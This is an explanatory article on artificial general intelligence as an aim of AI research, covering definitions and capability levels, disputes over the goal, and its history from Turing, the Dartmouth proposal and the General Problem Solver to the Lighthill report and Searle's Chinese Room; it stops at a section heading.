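# Artificial general intelligence as the goal of AI research: the history of the aim and the dispute over it

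## What is artificial general intelligence, and whose goal is it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine that could handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, but its exact definition is disputed. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a system that learns, reasons and applies knowledge across many domains at a human level or beyond. It also notes that people mean different things by "human-level" and that no test is universally accepted. Several leading AI companies nonetheless say they exist to build AGI, and many researchers treat it as the goal of their field. Others think the idea is too vague to aim at, out of reach or undesirable, and some think AGI already exists.

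The word "general" distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or a small family of tasks. Chess programs are the usual example of narrow AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, explained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for lay readers, that these programs examine enormous numbers of positions and so substitute computation for understanding. He estimated that beating a world champion this way takes about 200 million positions per second. A human grandmaster examines far fewer, partly by dividing a position into smaller problems and working out how they interact. The grandmaster can also read a newspaper and book a train, which the program cannot do. A faster search would not give it these abilities, because chess uses only some of the mechanisms of intelligence.

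A program can perform well and still be narrow. MYCIN, a medical program of 1974 that McCarthy also discussed, worked out which bacteria had infected a patient's blood and recommended a treatment. As long as its users respected its limits, it outperformed both practising doctors and medical students. It had concepts of bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none of a patient, a hospital, recovery, death, or events happening in time. Its users had to supply all of that from their own common sense.

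A general system would not need a new program for each new job. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of two systems, one that writes a new bedtime story every day with the user's children as characters, and another that beats any human at the board game Go. According to the paper, no single system did both in December 2024. An AGI would do both, and would also diagnose diseases and analyse poetry.

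Large language models make the contrast between narrow and general systems harder to draw. Developers train these models to predict text, and usually train them further to follow instructions and reason. In an interview with George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued that text prediction is a special task, though it may seem as narrow as chess. A system can only predict text well, he said, if it learns a good deal about the world as well as grammar, and what users can then ask of it becomes open-ended. If he is right, a narrow training task can produce a broad system, and whether a system is narrow depends on what it can do rather than on what its makers trained it to do.

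### Breadth and level

A system's generality, meaning how many things it can do, is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Much confusion about AGI comes from conflating the two. People mistake an impressive feat in one domain for progress toward generality, or clumsiness across many domains for a lack of it.

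*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, turned the distinction into a grid. Its levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's written English, for example, is measured only against that of fluent, literate adults. The example systems date from 2023, and their placement in the grid is approximate.

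| Level | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
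| Superhuman: better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

On the grid used by Morris and colleagues, chess programs rose one level in performance between Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Stockfish, but they became no more general. The grid places calculators at "level 0", for things that are not AI, so it does not rank them as superhuman even though they outperform people at arithmetic.

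A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on four tasks out of ten and at the 20th on the other six. Its average is above 50, but it fails the "Competent" standard because it falls short of the median skilled adult on most of the tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of September 2023 to be uneven in this way, "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They left open how many tasks count as "most", though they guessed that it would be a very high share and probably not all.

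Their grid has only two columns, but breadth comes in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this either-or treatment and proposed five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind levels track how well a system performs across tasks, while the alternative tracks how many tasks the system has mastered and how varied they are. The objection seems right, because a two-column grid has no good place for a program that plays every board game, which is broader than Stockfish but nowhere near general.

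Human-level AI is an older name for machines that match people in all areas. McCarthy preferred this term and used it in the title of his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*. Superintelligence, the bottom right corner of the grid, means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Early advocates of AGI expected human-level AI to lead to superintelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of those advocates, told Musser. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, and that some say it when they mean consciousness, which is distinct from both.

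Researchers mostly place AI systems on such a map using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing them. The scores are hard to interpret. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, warned that a machine that does well on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with the same mark could do. An exam tests only a few abilities, and the mark is a good guide to others only if they occur together, as they tend to in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, finds that existing benchmarks for AGI still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

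### Three meanings of "the goal of AI research"

People who call AGI the goal of AI research may mean the aim that the field's founders and professional bodies declared, a company's mission, or an individual researcher's reason for doing the work. These can differ, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

In 2007 McCarthy affirmed the founders' aim of human-level intelligence. He said the ultimate effort is to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do, but added that many people in particular research areas were "much less ambitious". The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), says its purpose is to advance the scientific understanding of the mechanisms behind thought and intelligent behavior, and their embodiment in machines. Its listed goals are to promote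 research and responsible use, to improve public understanding and the training of practitioners, and to guide research planners and funders. AGI is not among them. One could stretch "thought and intelligent behavior" to cover it, but AAAI could meet all its goals without anyone ever building a general machine.

Companies state the goal more explicitly. The mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at most work that has economic value. This standard is economic, whereas McCarthy's was the ability to solve problems and achieve goals. OpenAI's rival Anthropic used the term "transformative AI" rather than AGI in the mission statement that Morris and colleagues quote alongside OpenAI's.

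Employees do not always share their employer's research goals. Google DeepMind calls AGI a milestone and publishes methods for measuring progress toward it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to drop AGI as their guiding aim, and two of its sixteen authors, Katherine Heller and Andrew Smart, are Google employees.

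Many individual researchers work on problems that don't require general intelligence. AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research divided the subject into 17 topics, one of which was AGI. Its chapter on reasoning describes constraint solvers, programs that search for a combination of values that meets a long list of conditions. Engineers use them to verify that computer hardware and software behave correctly. This task requires reasoning well beyond human ability but no other skill, so researchers working on these solvers are trying to improve performance in the narrow column of the DeepMind grid. Another chapter describes security games, which use game theory (the mathematics of interaction between self-interested parties) to decide where to place scarce guards and patrols. US airports and ports have used the resulting systems, which need no abilities beyond this kind of scheduling.

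Such researchers do not necessarily reject the larger aim. AAAI surveyed 475 people for the report, and a little over half answered its questions on reasoning. Of these, 47% called research on human-level reasoning essential, and 43% said the same of reasoning within particular domains. These similar figures suggest that many see room for both. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* also applauds serious work on AGI, but does not discuss it further because it focuses on current and near-term systems.

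Morris and colleagues can fairly call human-level intelligence an "implicit or explicit north-star goal for many in our field". It was McCarthy's goal and is OpenAI's, but AI researchers in general do not spend their days working on it.

### Four disputes

People who argue about the aim usually disagree about one of four questions: whether anyone can define AGI, whether anyone can build it, whether anyone should try, and whether someone has already built it. A person's answer to one doesn't determine their answers to the rest, although the question of definition affects the other three.

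Morris and colleagues hold that the problem of defining AGI can be solved. They reviewed nine existing definitions, drew six principles from them and replaced the single threshold with levels, but they still had to leave open which tasks a general system must master. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that more precision would bring agreement, because people who define AGI differently often want different things from it. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its success on data outside its training set, and whether it can be trained for any task at all. A system might do well on one of these and badly on another.

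The debate over whether AGI is achievable has two strands, one conceptual and one about forecasting, that rarely engage with each other. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a conceptual objection when she told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that different problems need different abilities, some of which work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, engineering cannot produce general intelligence, though it might produce a machine with many separate abilities, which is all that some definitions of AGI require. Other people try to forecast AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the institute's panel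 would agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition based on professional work. Such forecasts do not address Gopnik's objection, and they have a mixed record. Stanford HAI's *AI100*, a talk at Stanford in November 2026, discussed why AI insiders, in a 2021 report, had underestimated how far developers would get by building larger language models.

People who are sure that AGI is possible can still disagree about whether to pursue it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found the idea of AI "obscene, anti-human and immoral", according to McCarthy's summary of his view. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object because they think a single contested target distorts research, and they want several specific goals instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by contrast, expresses the hope that AGI could speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help with some of humanity's most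 pressing problems.

The claim that AGI has already been achieved predates OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. That same year, Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging". The two groups largely agreed on what the models could do, but disagreed on whether breadth is enough or a general system must also be reliably good, which no further test of those models could have settled.

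Better models will not necessarily end the argument either, because critics can appeal to criteria other than breadth and level. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. By that standard, a machine could match skilled adults at every task on the list and still fall short.

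## Was general intelligence the aim from the start, and why did the field turn from it?

Several of AI's founders hoped for machines that could match people in every kind of thinking. They mostly wrote of this as a hope or a forecast while they built programs for puzzles, games and proofs. By the late 1970s most researchers had stopped trying to write general programs.

### Turing's game and the Dartmouth proposal

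Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, wrote about machine intelligence before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

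The game tests breadth, because the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet, adds two numbers and finds a checkmate. The game also tests imitation. The player takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong, answering 105,621 instead of 105,721, as a person might. Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and so play badly. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not matter if a machine did play well.

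In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. This is a modest standard compared with AGI, since a machine could meet it by fooling three in ten interrogators for five minutes each. Turing had a larger ambition, and at the end of the paper he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He could not decide whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or with teaching English to a machine with good sense organs, and thought researchers should try both.

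To get breadth without programming every ability, Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He estimated that programming everything by hand would take sixty people fifty years at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success.

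Turing called digital computers "universal machines" because a single computer can imitate any other machine that moves between definite states, provided that someone writes a new program for each one. Engineers therefore don't have to build new hardware for every job, but this leaves open whether any one program could do every job.

The field got its name five years later in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The proposal called for ten people to spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College. Their work would start from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

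In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that for every feature of intelligence, some machine could simulate it, but not that one machine could simulate them all. People often treat this conjecture as the founding commitment to AGI, but it would hold even if one program handled language, another formed abstractions and a third proved theorems. The proposal listed seven topics: programming, language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness in creative thinking. McCarthy and colleagues did not propose to combine these in one system, and they hoped only for a significant advance on "one or more" problems.

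Still, they wrote of a single "artificial intelligence problem" with several aspects, and they speculated that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself. This reads most naturally as a plan to study the whole of intelligence in pieces. McCarthy later cautioned against making too much of the occasion. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he discussed how far it was the beginning of AI and pointed out that the idea of thinking machines was already old.

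The statistician I. J. Good, who had served in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wanted machines to go well beyond human ability. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He added that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that wrote uninspired music and poetry and were "merely fantastically useful" for work such as retrieving information.

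*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the better-known version. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good no longer named a year, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. His target was what people now call superintelligence, and his argument assumes generality, since it relies on the machine being good at everything and therefore at designing machines.

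### The General Problem Solver

Turing and Good speculated, but Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program meant to be general, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they developed from 1957. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook by Peter Norvig, describes the "grandiose vision" that one program could solve any problem, given a suitable description. Simon announced that there were now machines in the world "that think, that learn and create".

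GPS separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. A user had to supply the facts: the starting state, the goal, the available actions with the conditions that each one requires, and a table showing which actions reduce which kinds of difference. The program then followed a procedure known as means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out an important difference.
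2. Look up an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the conditions for the action hold, take it and go back to step 1.
4. If they don't, make those conditions a new, smaller goal and apply the whole procedure to that.

Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The son is at home and should be at school, so the difference is distance. Driving reduces distance, but the car's battery is dead, so getting the car to work becomes the new goal. A new battery would achieve that, and a repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that one is needed. The parent can do this at once by telephone. The procedure has now worked back from the goal to an action the parent can take, and the parent can carry out the plan by telephoning the shop, having the battery fitted and driving to the school.

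Steps 1 to 4 contain nothing about cars or schools, so the same procedure will look for a proof in logic if the user replaces the facts with formulas and rules of inference. Much of the procedure came from watching people. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon recalled that they got many of the basic mechanisms by analysing what experimental subjects said aloud while solving problems.

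GPS solved a wide range of problems for its time, but they were small enough to solve without a computer. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) examined how the program represented problems, because a representation that suits one kind of task can exclude another. In a book two years later, Ernst and Newell reported that GPS could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simple integrals, and parsing short sentences.

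*Problems with GPS*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, lists several reasons why the program disappointed. GPS kept a complete description of the world at every step, which took a lot of storage. It could also undo one goal while pursuing another, which is a problem because people often want to achieve several goals at once. If the parent also has to pay the school's fee this morning, a program that works only on fixing the car may spend the fee money on the battery. And in many problems, the difference between the present state and the goal is a poor guide to action. At the start of a chess game, for example, knowing that checkmate is a long way off does not help a player choose a move.

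When the differences give poor guidance, the program has to search, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If there are *b* possible actions at each step and a plan takes *n* steps, there are *bⁿ* sequences to consider. Ten actions and six steps give a million sequences, which is manageable, but twenty steps give 10²⁰. A good rule of thumb that cuts the ten actions to three still leaves about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps, and more than 10²⁰ sequences of 42 steps. The founders knew about this problem but had no solution that worked across domains. In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues had already written that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, which is why they included the efficiency of calculation among their topics.

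The fixes that did work were specific to a domain. A person who understood the problem could shrink the search by choosing a better representation or a better table of differences, but then much of the intelligence was in that person's preparation. GPS had a general procedure but no general knowledge, and the knowledge turned out to be harder to provide than the procedure.

### Forecasts and a hypothesis

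Simon made his most famous forecast while work on GPS continued. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He was discussing employment, and he distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would find it economical to have them do. His claim about ability was still much broader than Turing's, and it had an earlier date. In 1985, the commercially useful AI programs in industry configured computer orders and advised on narrow technical questions.

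Simon had been too optimistic before. In 1958 he and Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. These forecasts failed, but they are good evidence that Simon, Newell and Minsky were aiming at machines that could do any human work, not just at narrow tools.

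By 1976 Newell and Simon were stating the general aim more carefully. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the machine can then carry out. Such a machine closely resembles a general-purpose computer. Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

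In Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. By "general intelligent action" they meant the same scope of intelligence that people show. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is close to many modern definitions of AGI.

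The hypothesis concerns what kind of system can have general intelligence, and it includes no date or plan for building one. Newell and Simon insisted that it was empirical and could be false. By their account, researchers tested it by identifying a task that calls for intelligence and then writing a program that could do it. They had done this scores of times, if not hundreds, starting with easy, well-structured tasks such as puzzles, games and scheduling. Most of the evidence from AI for a theory of general intelligence therefore came from narrow programs. Newell and Simon thought it would be "surprising and unappealing" if these programs had nothing else in common. They described GPS and its successors as part of a search for shared mechanisms, but by then many of their colleagues had other priorities.

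### The turn and the Lighthill report

Newell (1983) dated the change in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the disputes that had divided researchers and gives rough dates for each. He warned that he was a partisan in some of them. He placed the dispute between "power" and "generality" in 1965–1975 and said it changed which tasks interested people. A dispute between search and knowledge ran from 1965 to 1980 and led to an apparent change of paradigm. From 1975, researchers argued about toy tasks versus real ones and moved toward applications.

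More general methods tend to be less powerful because they can assume less about the problem. GPS could take on any problem that fitted its format, but a program written for one problem could exploit facts specific to that problem and would usually outperform GPS, so researchers who wanted results on a hard task had good reason to give up generality. According to Newell's dates, they were arguing about this trade-off for several years before the best-known attack on general AI appeared.

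That attack came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge famous for his work on fluid flow. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess AI, and in 1973 it published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*. He sorted the research into three categories, A, B and C. Category A was advanced automation, practical work such as reading printed characters and recognising speech. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the building of robots, in which he included most work on general-purpose intelligence. It supposedly formed a bridge between automation and brain research.

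Lighthill approved of automation and brain research because each had a clear purpose of its own, but he thought the bridge between them had failed. He argued that researchers had promised general-purpose robots and delivered programs that worked only in small artificial worlds. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same exponential growth that had held back GPS, and held that programs did well only where programmers had put in detailed human knowledge of a subject. He reported that most people in AI and related fields confessed to a "pronounced feeling of disappointment" about the previous twenty-five years.

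That year the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London on the claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill defended the claim against McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. Michie could cite Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to pick parts from a heap and assemble a toy car. He regarded such robots as experiments in combining perception, planning and action.

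In a review of the report, McCarthy attacked the classification itself. He argued that AI studies how to represent information and solve problems, and that researchers can study this independently of particular applications and of how brains do it. Lighthill's scheme had no category for such a science. It grouped any work that was neither useful automation nor biology with robotics, where it looked like a failed attempt to link two respectable subjects.

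McCarthy had the stronger argument here, since a mathematician could hardly object to studying a problem in the abstract. He was weaker on results, the evidence that mattered to funders. Neither he nor Michie could show a program that avoided the combinatorial explosion in more than one domain without new help from its authors. British support for AI shrank. In the United States, Congress had already told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency, the field's main funder, became less willing to pay for open-ended work.

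### Knowledge and measurement

The narrow programs that followed were often very good. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from the masses of their fragments. A chemical formula can have far too many possible structures to test one by one. The programmers asked expert chemists which structures the data ruled out and wrote the answers as rules, which the program used to discard most candidates before testing the rest. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on how much knowledge of its subject it contains and only slightly on how sophisticated its reasoning methods are.

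This lesson led to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, the medical program that had no concept of a patient, was one of them. Another, XCON, checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and chose the parts each one needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. General programs had produced no such savings, and companies rushed to buy expert systems. The drawbacks became clear later in the decade. Specialists had to keep the rules up to date by hand, and the systems had no common sense to help with cases the rules didn't cover.

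Researchers in the 1990s increasingly relied on measurement instead. In speech recognition, for example, American funders gave competing laboratories the same recordings and compared their transcripts by word error rate. This is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says ten words and the system gets one wrong and leaves out another, the error rate is 20%. Laboratories could see which methods worked and copy them, and the error rate fell from year to year. Similar contests covered searching documents and extracting facts from news reports.

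This appealed to a field with a history of failed forecasts because a researcher could make a small claim and prove it. But the ability to play chess does not improve a speech recogniser's word error rate, and while one researcher worked on breadth, a rival could work on the score. In his introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007), who works on general systems, attributes the turn to special-purpose solutions partly to the recognised difficulty of the original problem. He describes the result as a collection of loosely related subfields without a common foundation.

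Some researchers also thought the old aim was wrong in principle. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the imitation game was a poor experiment because a machine succeeds when a judge fails to notice a difference, so the result depends on the judge as well as the machine. They also thought it was a poor goal because it directs effort toward copying human peculiarities, such as the slow and mistaken addition in Turing's own example, when computers are most useful where they differ from people. They wanted machines that extend human thinking, as hydraulic power extends human muscle. In a later article they compared AI with flight, which engineers achieved after they stopped copying birds.

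Their argument is convincing against imitation but weaker against generality. An aircraft can fly to many places without imitating a bird, and a machine could handle the whole range of human tasks without trying to pass for a person. Their argument supports narrow AI only with the added premise that specialised tools help people more than a general system would. Researchers had long disagreed about that. According to Newell, the dispute over whether AI should replace people or help them began in 1960 and was still open in 1983.

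### The veterans who wanted the old aim back

Newell never gave up on generality. After his early successes, he concentrated on the inflexibilities that kept programs such as GPS from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell*. He spent his last decade on Soar, a single architecture that he and his colleagues intended to account for many kinds of thinking.

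Nils Nilsson, who had led work on Shakey, an early mobile robot, called for a wider return to the original goal in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He wrote that the field had set out to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, then moved toward "performance programs" with narrow expertise. He wanted to keep the narrow programs and expected a general system to use them as tools, as people do. Some language models now use calculators and search engines in much this way. In 2005, Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do.

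In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 lecture, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI so that humans did the parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. Minsky told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. At a 2011 symposium at MIT, Patrick Winston, a former director of its AI laboratory, put some of the blame on reduced funding after the Cold War and early attempts to make money from AI, but more on the field's division into specialties, each devoted to its own technique.

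These men had spent their careers on the methods that later researchers abandoned, so they had an obvious interest in the verdict. They also disagreed about the alternative. McCarthy wanted to express common sense in formal logic, while Minsky thought that a mind needed many different mechanisms and that no single formalism would be enough. But others also called for general-purpose systems. Wang dates a revival of these calls to about 2004–2007, inside and outside the mainstream, and writes that it made "human-level AI" less of a taboo. Around the same time, a smaller group of researchers began to organise under the name AGI.

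### Was AGI always the goal?

Wang reports that many in that group consider AGI to be simply the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the narrow work that had taken over the name. The early writings support much of this view. Turing hoped machines would compete in all intellectual fields, Simon expected them to do any human work, and Newell and Simon put "general intelligent action" into their central hypothesis. None of them was rewriting history to suit a later movement, though one might suspect Nilsson or McCarthy of doing so in the 1990s.

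The claim that general intelligence was always the field's aim is harder to defend. Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, most researchers didn't work toward a general machine or say that they did, and those who wanted one complained of being in a minority. Even in the early period, the aim had little influence on daily work. Newell, who was as committed to generality as anyone, wrote that AI "proceeds in large part by tackling one task after another". A founder could see each task as a step toward general intelligence, but a student who joined the field to improve speech recognition could do the same experiments without seeing them that way.

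The founders also had different aims. The Dartmouth conjecture would be true if separate machines simulated separate abilities, Turing's forecast required only a few minutes of convincing conversation, and Good wanted a machine that far surpassed human intelligence. Simon's forecast is the closest to the industry's present aim because he measured machines by the work they could do, as OpenAI's charter does. Conversing well or modeling the mind faithfully would not be enough to meet that standard.

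## Where did the terms "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" come from?

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 to name a claim about minds that he wanted to refute. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, but the term spread only after 2002, when a book's editors needed a title.

### Searle's two theses and the Chinese Room

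Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of what we can learn from computer simulations of thinking. According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their theories more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program is a mind that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the strength of the claim, not the capability of the machine.

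His main example was a narrow program, written by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

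Searle tested this claim by imagining that he did the program's work by hand:

1. He sits locked in a room. He knows English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. They call the first a script (the background information about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions, but he doesn't know this.
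3. They also give him rules in English, which they call the program. The rules tell him how to match symbols from different batches by their shapes alone, and which symbols to hand back.
4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he runs the program and understands nothing. He admitted that he had not disproved the claim that programs explain human understanding, but he saw no reason to think that he follows any such program when he reads English. He also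 denied that the computer understands the stories even partially, as he does German, and said that its understanding, like that of a car or an adding machine, "is zero".

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle had tried the argument on researchers at several universities, and he labelled each reply with the place where he had heard it. According to the systems reply, which came from Berkeley, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

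Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that the man would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if having the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

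The memorising step assumes that if anything inside the man understands Chinese, the man does too. A defender of the systems reply can reject this. People can't report much of what their brains do, such as working out distances from the slightly different images in the two eyes. If the memorised rules did produce a second understanding, the man might not notice it, and his honest statement that he knows no Chinese would not be evidence against it. Searle complained that the reply begs the question, because its supporters can point to nothing except correct answers. That is fair, but his own side relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands, which his opponents deny, so neither side can settle the dispute this way.

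The robot reply, from Yale, would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to things the robot sees and handles. Searle noticed that this concedes part of his case, because adding contact with the world implies that the program alone was not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and does the same work as before. The reply's concession damages strong AI as he had defined it, but a supporter could retreat to the claim that the right program together with the right contact with the world is enough. Searle had only his original intuition against that claim.

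Searle wrote that machines can think, since human beings are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

### Having a mind and having many abilities

Strong AI in Searle's sense does not depend on how many tasks a machine can perform. The table illustrates this with four cases from his paper. It classifies them as he would have, except for the thermostat, which John McCarthy said had beliefs.

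| | Without a mind | With a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Schank's restaurant program | A thermostat, if McCarthy was right |
| **Broad** | A robot that acts like a person but only runs a program | A human being |

McCarthy had written that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". A thermostat does only one thing, so on his view a machine doesn't need a range of abilities to have a belief. Searle thought this absurd. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory on which minds are everywhere cannot explain what is special about minds.

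Searle's most important example for AGI is an imagined robot whose behaviour matches a person's over a large range of situations. He agreed that observers would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind as long as they knew nothing more about it. Once they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, they would see it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". But the robot would keep all its abilities, and it would still meet many definitions of AGI.

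Accepting or rejecting Searle's argument therefore doesn't commit a person to any view about how soon AGI will arrive. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had claimed that a symbol system of the right kind could show general intelligent action. According to Searle, they had also claimed that computer cognition is exactly the same as human cognition. If his argument is right, the second claim is false, but the first could still be true.

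### How "strong AI" came to mean a capable machine

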